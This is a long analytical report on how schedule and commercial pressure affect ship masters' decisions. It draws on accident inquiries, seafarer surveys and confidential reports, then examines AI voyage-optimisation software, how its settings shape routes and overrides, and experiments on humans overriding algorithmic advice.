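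No collection of accident reports can establish how often schedules push masters into danger, since investigators seldom study voyages that end well. Suppose 40 out of 100 accident reports mentioned schedule pressure. If masters were under that pressure on 20% of voyages, an accident would be about 2.7 times as likely on a pressured voyage as on any other. If they were under it on 40% of voyages, accidents would be equally likely with or without it. At 60%, an accident would be less than half as likely on a pressured voyage, perhaps because people in a hurry pay more attention. The accident reports would look the same in all three cases. The four casualties here are even less representative, because they were chosen for involving a schedule.

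The *Rena* inquiry partly filled this gap. Expert navigators reconstructed 30 of the ship's earlier voyages from its plans, charts and logs, and the Commission checked their work against raw data. It also recovered the original charts for the last six coastal passages, including the one on which the ship grounded. The same master and second mate had served on most of the earlier voyages. The officers had often plotted the ship's position only once an hour, although the master's standing orders were to plot it every 10 to 15 minutes near the coast, and they had occasionally left the planned route to save distance.

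So the habits that led to the grounding were ordinary on this ship and had not sunk it before. A report on the last night alone would not have shown this. But a logbook does not record whether an officer felt hurried, and the Commission noted that officers could have good reasons to leave a planned track, such as avoiding another ship. The exercise also did not include other companies' ships, so it can't show whether *Rena*'s officers cut more corners than most.

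Pressure is also much harder to detect than a change of course. Sheen could quote the Zeebrugge memo because a manager had put his wishes in writing. If the manager had telephoned instead, the only evidence might have been the officers' memories. The amount of written evidence therefore depends on how a company communicates as well as on how hard it pushes. On *Rena*, the evidence about outside pressure is mainly two denials. They seem credible, but a master who had absorbed his company's expectations over several years might sincerely say that nobody had pressed him.

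Hindsight distorts the judgement of what the master should have done. The western route around the Scillies looks obviously right because *Torrey Canyon* did not take it and so met no trouble there. *Rena*'s shortcut looks absurd because the ship was lost to save one minute, but the second mate meant to pass a mile from the reef and considered the risk negligible. The Commission thought the ship would probably have passed safely at that distance with proper watchkeeping, so his worse mistake was not checking where the ship was going.

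Ship-tracking data would allow a fairer test. Researchers could take all the ships approaching ports with tidal limits, separate those running late for the tide from those with hours to spare, and compare how close each group passes to charted rocks. Nearly all of those voyages would end safely, and accident files lack records of safe voyages. When the Transport Accident Investigation Commission considered whether New Zealand needed official shipping routes along its coast, it found that nobody was collecting enough data on ship movements to tell, and it recommended that the regulator start collecting it.

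## What masters and officers report

Accident files leave out nearly every voyage that ends safely, but researchers can ask seafarers about those voyages. A team at Cardiff University's Seafarers International Research Centre did this between 2012 and 2016. Early in the project, *Understanding the Relationships Between Ship and Shore Personnel* (Turgo, Sampson and colleagues, 2013) reported hardly any existing research on how seafarers get on with people ashore. The few earlier studies suggested that managers could get messages to ships more easily than crews could get safety concerns to managers.

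### Prevented from acting

The Cardiff researchers observed nine voyages, interviewed 400 officers and ratings (crew below officer rank), and analysed about 2,500 questionnaires completed by seafarers from the UK, China, Singapore, India and the Philippines. *Mutual disrespect* (Linington, 2019) summarises the results for the Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime unions. Almost a third of the officers who responded said that shore staff had prevented them from acting in the best interests of the crew, and 18% said the same about the best interests of the ship.

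The figures may differ because a company has its own reasons to look after its ship. What is best for a crew can include better food or an early flight home, which cost money and may have little to do with safety. The higher figure probably includes many disputes that SOLAS regulation V/34-1 doesn't cover. The 18% is a better guide to arguments about the ship's safety, but it could also include arguments over spare parts.

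It is also unclear who counts as shore staff. Linington writes mostly about company managers, but Turgo and colleagues set out to study dealings with pilots, surveyors, inspectors, service engineers and ships' agents. An officer thinking of a port inspector was in effect answering a different question from one thinking of the company's office.

In one case from the research, a master asked to change course to avoid a typhoon, and managers ashore resisted. Linington doesn't say whether the ship changed course. The master had no legal need to ask, so both sides seem to have treated a large detour as partly the company's decision, as in the *El Faro* emails about the Old Bahama Channel.

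### Orders in writing

*'Between a rock and a hard place'* (Sampson, Turgo and colleagues, 2019) draws on 303 interviews with navigating officers and engineers on cargo ships. The interviewers asked them to discuss vignettes, which are short descriptions of a situation. These vignettes came from real life, although researchers commonly use fictionalised ones (Sampson and Johannessen, 2020, *Turning on the tap*).

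The method suits officers who are worried about their jobs, because they can discuss somebody else's dilemma without admitting to anything. But people do not always do what they say they would, and a story about a quarrel with the office probably reminds them of other quarrels.

Sampson and colleagues concluded that officers had lost trust in their companies, and that the resulting fear affected their decisions enough to cause "a degree of organisational paralysis". According to Linington, some officers responded by following instructions they believed were unsafe, but asked for them in writing first. Some put off acting until the office decided, and others went ahead without approval and accepted the consequences.

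Asking a manager to put an order in writing can help, because he may decide not to give it if he has to put his name to it. If he does send it, an investigator can later find a record of what would otherwise have been only a hint. But if the master obeys, the ship still sails into the bad weather, and the email at best protects his reputation without helping the rest of the crew.

The researchers found evidence that some masters and officers felt unable to act independently even in an emergency. Waiting for the office can increase the danger, even if it seems more cautious, because a ship heading for a storm at 14 knots gets 84 miles closer in six hours. The researchers also thought masters had too little protection against dismissal to resist their managers.

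Officers also protected themselves by keeping quiet. Barely a third of the seafarers said they always told shore staff the whole truth about what was happening on board, and some covered up for colleagues, even over something as serious as an oil spill. Managers who suspect they are getting half the story will ask more questions, which seafarers are likely to take as a further sign of distrust.

### What the office can see

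Around 2000, most ships faxed a daily report to their managers, so the office might not learn of a detour until the ship was well into it. Ships can now send their course, speed and engine data ashore continuously, so someone in the office can notice a change of course within minutes and ask about it while the master can still turn back.

The master then has to defend the detour before it has done any good. A daily report would have shown the detour after it was over, along with the day's weather that explained it. According to Linington, the Cardiff study found that others could now second-guess decisions officers used to make alone.

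Splash247's opinion piece *The master's responsibility* says masters now often send passage plans ashore for approval. The ISM Code still gives these masters overriding authority, but in companies that require approval, a master who wants a longer route has to persuade the office before leaving port.

Commercial pressure is much older than the satellite link. A columnist for Seatrade Maritime recalls that a hundred years ago, masters who reached port after a storm used to "note protest", making a formal statement about the weather to protect themselves against accusations of dawdling. The columnist complains that charterers' staff now send angry messages at any hour during the voyage because they multiply 15 knots by 24 hours and think the ship should cover 360 miles every day, with no allowance for wind or waves.

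People ashore can also use the link to change things on board. CHIRP's *When 'Routine' Becomes Risky* includes a report of a supplier updating the software of a galley refrigerator on a very large yacht without telling the crew, while the yacht was entering a confined harbour. The update caused a surge in power demand, and the power management system shut down other equipment, including navigation displays. CHIRP worries that moving technical control ashore leaves crews less able to anticipate and deal with trouble.

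### Reports in confidence

CHIRP runs a British programme that takes confidential reports from seafarers, contacts the companies or authorities concerned, and publishes the cases without names. Its *Annual Digest of Reports and Insight Articles 2025-26* (2026) counts 330 reports in 2025, from commercial ships, yachts, fishing vessels, ports and other parts of the industry.

In one case in the digest, a ship's manager told the crew to pump out oily water from the engine room without using the separator that cleans it. When they said this was illegal, he shouted at them and threatened their jobs. They went to the designated person ashore, a post the ISM Code created for situations like this one, but they said this person was trying to hide the problem.

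CHIRP's *Inappropriate pressure placed on the master* describes pressure from charterers. A large ship had permission to sail to its next port with both anchors damaged. The charterers advised the master not to tell the port, which would have insisted on a tug escort. CHIRP says a master must refuse such a request and should report it in writing to the designated person. This differs from asking for a written order, because the master writes to object and doesn't then obey. CHIRP also criticised the ship's managers for not supporting the master's openness with the port.

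Masters can pass commercial pressure on to their officers. In a 2026 report, an officer on night watch in a crowded shipping lane slowed down to let another vessel clear ahead, so that the officer's own ship could overtake without leaving the lane. The next morning, the master objected that the officer had no authority to change speed because it affected the arrival time. CHIRP thought the officer had acted correctly under the collision regulations. After such an objection, an officer may hesitate to slow down the next time.

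Another report describes a refusal that worked. A master told the ship's safety officer to issue a permit for someone to enter a fuel tank at sea and repair an underwater light. The officer found that the crew could not empty or ventilate the tank properly, and refused. The master insisted and said the officer had no authority to refuse, but the work did not go ahead.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the safety officer was a gate. Nobody was supposed to enter the tank without a permit, so the officer only had to withhold a signature to prevent entry. By contrast, a master who receives a route that is already in the voyage plan has to act to stop it. The person with overriding authority is also sometimes the one applying the pressure, as in this case.

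CHIRP accepts reports in good faith, and people write to it because something has gone wrong, so its files cannot show how common these problems are. They probably also miss many cases. In 2025 CHIRP published a complaint about filthy living conditions on a ship. An armed guard who was aboard temporarily had made the complaint because the crew were too afraid of reprisals to do so.

### Ten days of severe weather

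Sometimes a master never gets as far as objecting. *Decisions by many, responsibility by one* (Kapoor, 2026) describes a 20-year-old ship that Kapoor took on to manage after other firms avoided it. The Cyprus Mail identifies Kapoor as chief operating officer of the Oesterreichischer Lloyd Shipping Group.

The ship sailed to China by way of Cape Town and followed its weather routing advice closely. The voyage seemed uneventful until a message arrived that the ship had structural damage and that seawater might be getting into the holds. It had been in severe weather for nearly ten days. Asked why nobody had reported it earlier and why he had not challenged the route, the master replied that he had sent his noon reports, the ship's daily summary of position and weather, to the owners, charterers and managers. He said "someone should have seen it and advised" and that he was "just following instructions".

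Nobody in this account overruled the master or threatened him. He seems to have taken silence from shore as approval, while the people ashore took routine reports to mean that nothing was wrong. More data would not have helped, because the reports already contained the warning and nobody acted on it. If anything, knowing that so many people received the reports made him less inclined to decide for himself.

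Kapoor writes that masters today are expected to comply strictly with routing instructions and that any deviation can have commercial consequences. BIMCO's standard clause gives masters more freedom than that, but Kapoor is right about the consequences, which the owners in the Kanmon Strait arbitration faced.

Kapoor's account is a single anecdote, told to support an argument, and he doesn't name the ship or give the date. The hull may already have been weak, and another route might have damaged it as well. His account is still more persuasive than most such complaints because he is a manager, and managers were among those who received the noon reports. He also recalls being told by a superintendent, who oversees ships from ashore, that responsibility for incidents on board lay entirely with the ship. An official who believes that can question a master's decisions without expecting to be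 held responsible for the result.

### The office's side

The Cardiff question covers every time an officer felt prevented from doing the right thing, even when the officer was wrong. The 18% may well include cases where a manager stopped a master from making a mistake. Linington's account gives no figure for how often shore advice prevented an accident.

Advice from outside the ship can improve a master's decision. In CHIRP's *Maritime Feedback* (2026), a harbour pilot describes the captain of a small ship who meant to sail on despite a forecast of strong wind and waves of 2.5 to 3.5 metres. The pilot suggested taking shelter. The captain declined at first but changed his mind after they spoke again shortly before the pilot left. He might have resented the same advice from his own office. In the case of *El Faro*, though, the office had nobody following the storm who could have given such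 advice.

Shore offices can also support a cautious master. Cyprus Shipping News' *Safety Trumps Savings* (2022) explains that masters often receive competing routes because owners and charterers use different weather services. In its example, the master of a 33,000-tonne bulk carrier received two very different recommendations, and the charterer's went through the Bering Sea, where winds of up to force 7 and waves of 5 metres were forecast. A second recommendation may confuse a master, but the master can also use it as evidence if a charterer asks why the ship took the longer route.

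Nautilus International's *As shipmasters shoulder responsibility, they should have final authority*, a published letter, reports that a Dutch accident investigation concluded that the company would sometimes be right to overrule the master. The letter writer objects that the investigators assumed the owner's advice would be sound, and asks who is to judge that. In the writer's experience, owners propose unsafe courses far more often than masters do. Part of the investigators' aim seems achievable without a company veto, since a well-informed office can tell the master that a plan looks dangerous and leave the decision on board.

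In *The relationships between seafarers and shore-side personnel*, Sampson, Acejo and colleagues at Cardiff (2016) asked companies to consider what undesirable effects shore staff's targets might have. They also recommended staffing offices around the clock, sending managers without sea experience to spend time on ships, and leaving more decisions to the people on board. They wanted senior officers to have permanent jobs, but the reason they gave was pressure from port staff rather than from the company.

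### How far to trust the figures

Officers who recall being prevented from acting are giving one side of a disagreement, and Linington doesn't report how the researchers chose their respondents. With some 2,500 questionnaires, chance alone would probably shift the 18% by only a couple of points, but the error could be much larger if officers with grievances were overrepresented.

The period the question covered matters even more. Cardiff University's *Combatting crime and corruption in many of the world's ports* reports that just over 20% of respondents had dealt with drunk port officials "at some stage in their career", so at least one question in the project covered whole careers. Suppose the question about the ship's best interests did too, and the average officer had served for 15 years. If the risk was the same every year, 18% over a career would be about 1.3% a year, which would suggest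 an occasional crisis. If the question covered only the previous year, the annual figure would be 18%, nearly 14 times as high, which would suggest a routine problem.

Other biases make the figures too low. An officer who has given up proposing detours can truthfully answer that nobody prevented one. According to Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care*, under-reporting of problems on board is probably widespread, and seafarers on precarious contracts are nervous about risking their jobs. The same fear could affect their answers to a questionnaire, even an anonymous one.

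The five countries include three of the largest suppliers of seafarers, China, India and the Philippines, but not Russia, Ukraine or Indonesia. Contracts also differ between countries. *Forgotten keyworkers* (2021), a study of British seafarers in the pandemic, notes that most seafarers worldwide have fixed-term contracts, but that 88% of the British participants in a 2016 study by Sampson and colleagues had permanent ones. Officers with secure jobs might come under less pressure, but they might also argue more and so report losing more arguments. A single percentage for all five countries cannot show any such difference.

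The kind of company may matter too. *Production and protection*, an interview study of seafarers on Norwegian- and Greek-controlled ships, found that they handled similar pressures in similar ways but experienced them differently. The difference seemed to depend on whether company relations were close, as in many small firms, or businesslike, as in the large ones.

The Cardiff fieldwork is about ten years old, and no survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated its question about being prevented from acting. The newer surveys concentrate on stress and leaving the profession. The crew recruiter Danica Crewing Services found rising stress and more early retirements in 2025, along with some improvements in welfare, according to Maritime Risk International's *Crew under increased pressure warns the latest annual Seafarer Survey*. Danica's hundreds of respondents were mainly Eastern Europeans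 and Filipinos.

A World Maritime University study had 4,372 respondents, a quarter of them from India. Marina Civil's *More Than Half of US Mariners Intend to Leave the Job* (2026) reports that over half of the roughly 500 American respondents planned to leave their jobs within five years. These departures could make refusals more or less common. A master about to retire has no next contract to lose and can refuse more freely, but some of those leaving may be the people most willing to argue with the office.

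## AI routing and scheduling tools at sea

The routes that charterers and shore offices send to masters often come from voyage optimisation software, which recommends a route and speed that minimise cost, fuel or time within set limits. Suppliers insist that the master stays in command, which is legally correct. But people other than the master usually choose the software's settings, and those settings largely determine how often the master has reason to object.

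### From fuel model to recommended route

A routing program needs a model of the ship that predicts its speed and fuel consumption in different weather. *Estimation and Optimization of Ship Fuel Consumption in Maritime* (2026), a review, distinguishes physics-based models from data-driven ones, which learn from records of past voyages. The tanker company Ardmore Shipping uses a hybrid of the two. According to Riviera, building a model of a particular ship takes one or two months, and machine learning then keeps refining it.

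Another supplier, Sofar Ocean, says its models predict fuel use within 2% and speed within half a knot for most ships (MarineLink, *Sofar Ocean Launches Wayfinder Explore Voyage Optimization Solution*, 2026). At 13 knots, an error of half a knot adds up to about half a day over a two-week crossing. But the same error would probably affect every route the program compares, so the program may be better at ranking routes than at predicting arrival times.

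The program combines the ship model with forecasts of wind, waves and currents. Michael O'Brien of the weather company StormGeo told a webinar in November 2025 that AI forecasts were more accurate than any others but still imperfect, Riviera reported. No detailed forecast covers the whole of a long crossing, so the program has to recalculate along the way.

Someone also has to decide what the program minimises. *Weather Routing*, a chapter of a navigation manual, explains that the "optimum" route can mean the safest and most comfortable, the fastest, the one that burns least fuel, or any combination of these. The program in *Operational Optimal Ship Routing Using a Hybrid Parallel Genetic Algorithm* (2008) minimises a single score, α*T* + (1 − α)*C*, where *T* is the time at sea and *C* measures how badly wind and waves affect the ship. The value of α sets the balance, from 0 (only safety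 and comfort count) to 1 (only time counts).

If a northern track has a *C* of 9 and takes 0.96 days less than a southern track with a *C* of 5, the program picks the northern track whenever α is above about 0.81. A master who sees only the recommended line on the chart can't tell whether someone set α at 0.82, which makes the choice close, or at 0.99, which gives the waves almost no weight.

Hard limits rule out some routes, however much time those routes would save. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of planning methods, mentions limits on the ship's motions and on the forces that bend and twist the hull. The software company ZeroNorth says in *How voyage optimisation reduces fuel, emissions and risk* (2026) that it builds in maximum wave heights, wind limits and restricted zones.

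The program then searches for the best route and speeds within those limits. The 2008 paper uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate routes, drops the worst and makes new ones by combining and slightly altering the others. *BERS* (2026), which presents an algorithm for ships due to arrive at a set time, cites earlier programs that search grids or networks of waypoints.

The recommendation goes to the ship, the office or both. ZeroNorth includes estimates of how the change would affect fuel, arrival time, carbon emissions and exposure to bad weather.

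After the voyage, someone can compare the route sailed with the route advised or another alternative. One shipowner asked ABS, an organisation that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, to estimate how much fuel a routing service had saved. *Optimum Weather Routing, Evaluation of Fuel Savings* describes how ABS combined the ship's tracking signals with a reconstruction of the actual weather, calculated the energy needed for the voyage, and considered an alternative path. This is a sensible way to check a routing service, but a company that reviews its own captains this way may be less careful to avoid hindsight than the arbitrator in the Kanmon Strait case was.

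ZeroNorth says that its safety limits reflect the ship's characteristics and "company risk appetite", and that every plan stays within the terms of the charter. Riviera reports that Ardmore considers market conditions when it optimises speed. Kongsberg's *Optimising voyages and commercial performance* describes tools for shipowners, charterers and fleet managers. None of these descriptions gives the master a part in choosing the objective or the limits, although a company could ask for the master's opinion. If the program belongs to a time charterer, the people who choose the wave limit may not work for the company that employs the crew.

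### Lowering the wave limit

Suppose a ship costs $20,000 a day to hire and burns 30 tonnes of fuel a day at $600 a tonne, so each day at sea costs $38,000. At 13 knots, a 300-mile detour takes 300/(13 × 24) = 0.96 days and costs about $36,500.

Suppose the program compares three tracks across the North Pacific and minimises cost, subject to a limit on wave height. For simplicity, the ship keeps to 13 knots on all three.

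| Track | Distance | Highest waves forecast | Extra cost | The program recommends it if the limit is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 4,200 miles | 7 metres | none | 7 metres or more |
| Middle | 4,350 miles | 5.5 metres | $18,300 | at least 5.5 but below 7 metres |
| Southern | 4,500 miles | 4.5 metres | $36,500 | at least 4.5 but below 5.5 metres |

A limit of 8 metres puts the northern track in the voyage plan, and a master who would rather go south has to justify spending $36,500. If the limit is 5 metres, the plan already uses the southern track, so the master has nothing to refuse. A charterer who still wants the northern track has to ask someone to raise the limit, which is awkward to do in writing. In the refusal rule used earlier, the lower limit reduces the personal harm to the master from going south to almost nothing, because everyone already expects the later arrival.

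A low limit that forced this detour on 100 crossings a year would cost about $3.65 million, and masters might consider many of the detours pointless. But the company would decide once, in the office, how much to pay for safety, which seems better than leaving each master to justify the cost of their own detours.

The limit is also only as reliable as the forecast behind it. Cyprus Shipping News reports that, for the bulk carrier whose master received two competing routes, the charterer expected waves of up to 5 metres. The other routing firm, Fleetweather, expected 6 to 7 metres near Unimak Pass in Alaska's Aleutian Islands and proposed a southern route that took 18 hours longer. A program with a 6-metre limit would have allowed the northern route on the charterer's figures and forbidden it on Fleetweather's. The master agreed to go south. The article is Fleetweather's own account, and because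 the ship never took the northern route, nobody found out what conditions it would have met there.

These figures are for significant wave height, which is roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves. The largest single waves can be about twice as high, so a crew could still meet a 10-metre wave under a 6-metre limit.

A program that minimises cost will also often choose a route close to the limit, because the cheap routes tend to be there. Suppose the limit is a wave height of 6 metres, the forecast for the chosen route is 5.8 metres, and forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The chance that the waves will exceed the limit is then about 42%. The real chance may be higher, because when a program compares hundreds of routes, those with overly mild forecasts are more likely to appear cheap and within the limit. A company can allow for this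 by using a pessimistic forecast to check whether a route stays within the limit.

### Tools in service

DeepSea Technologies supplies Ardmore with its voyage optimisation program, Pythia. After a full-scale trial, the companies announced in March 2024 that Ardmore was adopting it across its fleet (Whiston, 2024, *DeepSea Technologies partners with Ardmore Shipping in driving AI adoption*). The tanker *Ardmore Seahawk* was one of the trial ships. In Riviera's *Ardmore Shipping is treating AI adoption as a core strategy*, Ardmore's director of innovation, Garry Noonan, says there is always some resistance until a company can prove the benefits.

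In 2025 Ardmore began installing DeepSea's Neuro, a device that delivers data from the ship with less delay. In Noonan's account, reported in *Bringing AI on to the bridge* (Strong, 2026), most of the program's advice concerns small adjustments, such as slowing slightly in a current or changing course an hour earlier than the crew would have. Noonan thinks that fresher data make the guidance "worth acting on rather than something to second-guess". That is reasonable for a small change of speed, but a master should still question a recommended route past a storm.

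Ardmore also uses a weather routing firm, WetterWelt, whose meteorologists support every voyage. Noonan credits weather routing with saving 1,289 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, up from 546 in 2023. The 2025 saving equals roughly 400 tonnes of fuel, or about $250,000 at $600 a tonne. The whole fleet's emissions fell by 14% that year, but the company was also renewing hull coatings and testing biofuel, so the software doesn't account for the whole drop. Noonan says the rollout could go well on one ship and stall on another where nobody took the time to explain the system and listen to the crew's concerns.

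DeepSea Technologies' *End-to-end Voyage Automation with real-time action* advertises software that carries out the voyage plan itself instead of only advising the crew, and lists commercial pressure among the reasons crews depart from optimal plans. The company also reports its chief technology officer's argument that a captain can't keep adjusting the speed throughout a voyage. Automatic speed control would spare the officers some tedious work, but it would also make the program's choice the default from hour to hour, so the master would become what Baum and Laux call a switch.

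Routing software sometimes favours a longer route. In a pilot reported in July 2026, the Dutch company Heerema used a program from the French firm Amphitrite to route its crane vessel *Sleipnir* from Rotterdam to New York and back. MarineLink's *Voyage Optimization Pilot Cuts Sleipnir Vessel's Atlantic Transit by 2.5 Days* (2026) reports that the program, trained on five years of the ship's data, sent the ship north around a developing storm on the way out, which gave it tailwinds and kept it close to the shortest route. On the way back, the program chose a longer route to use the Gulf Stream. The companies claim savings of 2.5 days and up to 18% of carbon emissions. These results come from one winter pilot, but they suggest that a northern track near a storm can be a good choice.

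Scheduling software affects masters before they leave the berth. The University of Plymouth is developing AI tools for the ferry company DFDS, which sails between Dover and the French ports of Calais and Dunkirk. Adan Lopez-Santander, a lecturer at the university, told Riviera's webinar that the models help ferries load so that they can leave as early as possible, avoid congestion and arrive on time. The managers of *Herald of Free Enterprise* also wanted early departures. Schedules produced by the software can avoid the same mistake if they include time for the crew to close and check the doors, and if a crew who need longer can take it without an argument.

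### A price on every override

ZeroNorth says that when a master overrides a suggested route, its system "quantifies the impact on fuel, arrival time and exposure". The company presents this as a way of preserving the master's authority, and it may well be if the master sees the figures before deciding. A master who fears that a detour will be very expensive may learn that it costs $9,000. Another may reasonably drop the idea after seeing that a detour costs $36,500 and barely reduces the waves the ship will meet.

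The company could also use the same numbers in the master's next appraisal. ZeroNorth doesn't specify who receives them or whether the company keeps a total for each master. Under regulation V/34-1, a calculation is hardly an attempt to prevent or restrict a decision. But a master who knows that the office will see what the decision cost may decide differently, just as a master who expects to lose a contract would.

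A calculation of what a detour cost in fuel and time also leaves out any accident the detour prevented. ZeroNorth's system helps by including exposure, but a manager can add up dollars over a quarter much more easily than metres of wave height. A fairer system would also record the risks a master took by accepting the cheaper route.

Suppliers disagree somewhat about how to interpret an override. Hechmann, writing for Sofar in *Realised savings depend on execution, not just optimisation*, says masters usually have good reasons to ignore advice. The forecast may not match the sea, the recommended engine speed may be unrealistic, or the advice may arrive two days late. He treats low adherence as evidence that the system isn't good enough, and thinks a master who follows obviously wrong advice takes on a risk that belongs to others.

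DeepSea Technologies' *Compliance and operational variance* puts more emphasis on the crew. It calls measured compliance a useful indicator and quotes a fleet manager, Erkut Denizci, who says that a captain left on his own wouldn't put the ship's performance first. Denizci adds that captains value performance but may have other priorities. Safety should be one of those priorities, so a captain who puts efficiency second is not necessarily doing anything wrong.

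Hechmann also expects good records to separate avoidable costs "cleanly" from necessary judgement. They probably can when a ship ran its engine too fast on a calm day, but it is much harder to tell whether the cost of a detour around a storm was avoidable.

The container shipping company Seaspan has used such data more constructively. It analysed how its ships manoeuvred when entering and leaving port, using data from Orca AI, a system that helps officers keep watch. Torsten Pedersen, who led the rollout, says managers gave captains feedback, recognised the best performers and saw immediate improvements in safety (*AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, The Maritime Executive). His account concerns ship handling rather than routing, but a company could treat overrides similarly by praising masters for well-founded detours.

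In The Nautical Institute's *STEER Project* (2026), the leaders of a research project on technology at sea describe crews as cautious about surveillance and say seafarers need to understand that systems now record their decisions more than ever before. People ashore say they support putting safety before speed. In the poll at Riviera's webinar, 84% said any amount of extra time was justified to avoid high-risk areas. Riviera doesn't report how many people voted, and voting didn't commit anyone to paying for the extra time.

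### How often masters depart from the advice

Researchers have counted overrides in other kinds of work, but no independent investigation or study seems to have measured how often masters depart from AI routing advice. The available figures come from suppliers. *An empirical study of the performance of weather routing service* compared distance, sailing time and fuel on North Pacific voyages, but included relatively few records because the data are difficult to collect.

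Sofar's figures are the most detailed. Hechmann reports that a large dry bulk operator made 1,400 voyages with Sofar's system in 2025. Crews followed about 80% of the advice on engine speed and 84% of the route suggestions. In May 2026, three customers accepted every route suggestion. Sofar says acceptance above 80% is normal among its customers.

Masters at the bulk operator didn't follow about one in six route suggestions, which suggests they weren't simply obeying the program. But the figure combines large and small changes, and Hechmann doesn't report how many rejections concerned safety. A master who often rejects changes that would save a little fuel may still accept a route that leads towards a storm.

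The 100% figures are harder to interpret, because they could reflect either excellent advice or masters who have stopped questioning it. Experience does seem to make people check less. In a survey of maritime professionals by the research firm Thetius and the software company Marcura, 47% said they would spend much less time checking an AI system's output if it had proved reliable, according to The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Uses AI Every Day*. The survey covered AI at work generally, and the respondents weren't necessarily masters.

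Hechmann's savings figures also suggest why an office might care about a single refusal. The operator gained $9.7 million, or about $6,900 per voyage, so one $36,500 detour would cancel the average gain from about five voyages. Sofar measures the gain against the latest workable plan, a more demanding comparison than the original departure plan. But the estimate still depends on an assumption about what the ship would have done without the advice, and the supplier has an interest in reporting a large number.

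Masters' replies to routing advice could provide better data on disagreement. *Minimum Standards for Provision of Weather Routeing Services*, which the Dutch government publishes, says that masters should respond to all routing advice with at least their position, course and speed. It also says that the service should encourage them to state the route they would prefer, using their professional judgement about safety. If services kept these replies, researchers could compare them with the routes sailed. The replies would still understate disagreement, because a master may expect the charterer to read them.

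### Technology in casualty reports

The Nautical Institute's *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward*, the first report of the STEER Project, covers ship technology more broadly. The Institute and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, reviewed 471 maritime casualties between 2005 and 2025 and identified technology as the direct cause in 35, or about 7%. Safety management failures were present in 89% of those 35 cases and inadequate resourcing in 77%, according to The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (2026).

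Even when investigators identified a technological cause, they nearly always found a problem with the company's safety management as well. Of the 471 cases, 43.1% involved at least one human-factor cause connected with equipment and workplace conditions. Technology-related casualties more often involved systems that people misused, misunderstood or ignored than systems that broke. On *El Faro*, for example, the crew didn't know about the weather software's built-in delay.

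An older study by Cardiff University's seafarers' research centre examined 693 accident reports from six countries between 2002 and 2016. It similarly found that ineffective use of technology was an immediate or contributory cause in 115 cases, and technical failure in 80, according to Riviera.

This evidence supports few conclusions about routing software. The published summary of the STEER review gives no separate figure for it, and 35 casualties spread over two decades and many kinds of equipment would leave very few routing cases to analyse. It is also unclear whether management failures were less common in the other 436 cases. Some of the people who ignored a system were presumably wrong to do so, and those cases would support following its advice.

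The STEER findings suggest that before a company blames a master for misusing a program, it should check, for example, whether anyone trained the master on that ship and whether the crew had time to learn the system. The project found that seafarers don't object to new technology itself, but more often complain about poor support, excessive alarms and systems that don't fit life on board.

Suppliers could find out about such problems earlier. Shamoun (2026), in *Seaways All hands on tech*, describes a recent project that was meant to design a product around its users, but the engineers developing the product weren't at the simulator tests to watch people use it. A specialist at the company complained that managers thought they knew better than the research, or overruled it for commercial reasons.

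### How the tools can strengthen a master

A good program can make a refusal easier to defend. Better forecasts warn the master earlier, when a small change of course may still be enough. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, better forecasts also raise the master's chance of knowing what each route is worth, if the master receives the forecasts and the alternatives as well as the final recommendation. Sofar says its ocean sensors can improve forecast accuracy by up to 50%, but this maximum doesn't show the typical improvement.

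Wayfinder Explore, which Sofar launched in October 2026, gives masters the same weather and ship data that Sofar's routing staff use. Masters can move waypoints, change the engine speed and compare the cost of each option. This lets a master test an alternative route before proposing it, which a recommended line on a chart does not allow. Fleet trials were due to start in the last quarter of 2026.

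The program also records routing decisions, including the forecast and ship model used to make them, according to Ship & Bunker's *Sofar Ocean Launches Self-Service Voyage Optimisation Tool* (2026). Such a record might have helped the master of the *Hill Harmony*, who offered arbitrators only a vague statement about an earlier storm, or it might have shown that the forecast gave him no reason to go south. Masters with good reasons for their decisions would gain most from these records, as long as they can add information the program lacks, such as a cracked hatch cover or an exhausted crew, and can get a copy if there is a dispute.

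Human routers can help too. MarineLink's *Human Judgement Critical to Voyage Planning* (2026), by Sofar's Jessica Topal, describes routers as impartial intermediaries between captains and operators, especially when a risk such as war can't be quantified. Sofar's routers aren't quite impartial, since its customers are operators. But a captain who wants to avoid a danger zone is in a stronger position if a specialist whom the operator trusts agrees.

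Software may also let ships hurry less. Ships often rush to a port and then wait at anchor for a berth. Admiralty, the British publisher of nautical charts, describes an alternative called just-in-time arrival, where the ship slows down to arrive when the port is ready. It cites an estimate that if all container ships calling at Rotterdam in 2018 had known 12 hours ahead when a pilot would board, their emissions in those 12 hours could have fallen by 4%.

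The saving can be much larger on a longer approach. Suppose a ship has 1,000 miles to go. At 14 knots it arrives in about 71 hours and waits 12 hours for a berth, while at 12 knots it arrives as the berth becomes free. If fuel use per day rises with the cube of speed, the slower passage burns about 27% less. The crew also no longer have to hurry only to wait for a berth, and an officer who slows down for traffic is less likely to get a complaint about it.

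But the slower ship uses up its spare time as it sails. At the start, it could make a detour of about 167 miles and still arrive on time by speeding up to 14 knots. Halfway there, the longest possible detour is about 83 miles, and near the port it is almost zero. A ship that had hurried would still have its 12 spare hours. A master on a just-in-time schedule may therefore have less room to avoid bad weather late in the voyage without losing the berth, unless the office adds a few spare hours to the arrival time and agrees that the master may use them without asking.

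## Studies of people who may override algorithms

Judges, doctors, job centre clerks and retail buyers also work with software that recommends a decision they are free to reject. Their overrides are easier to study than a master's because they make many similar decisions and because an experimenter can give them bad advice without endangering a ship.

### Experiments with good and bad advice

Before his critique of oversight policies, Green ran an early experiment with Chen, *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They recruited 554 people online, none of them judges, to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial. The answers had no effect on the defendants. Each participant assessed 25 defendants, and some also saw a risk program's estimate. Those who saw it did better than those who didn't, but worse than the program alone. Participants were also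 bad at assessing their own accuracy and the program's, and the program raised their estimates more for black defendants than for white ones.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) later pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Gaube and colleagues call it "synergy" when a person and an AI together outperform either alone, and treat this as the most demanding standard for oversight. A master needs to meet a lower standard, which is to notice and reject the occasional dangerous route.

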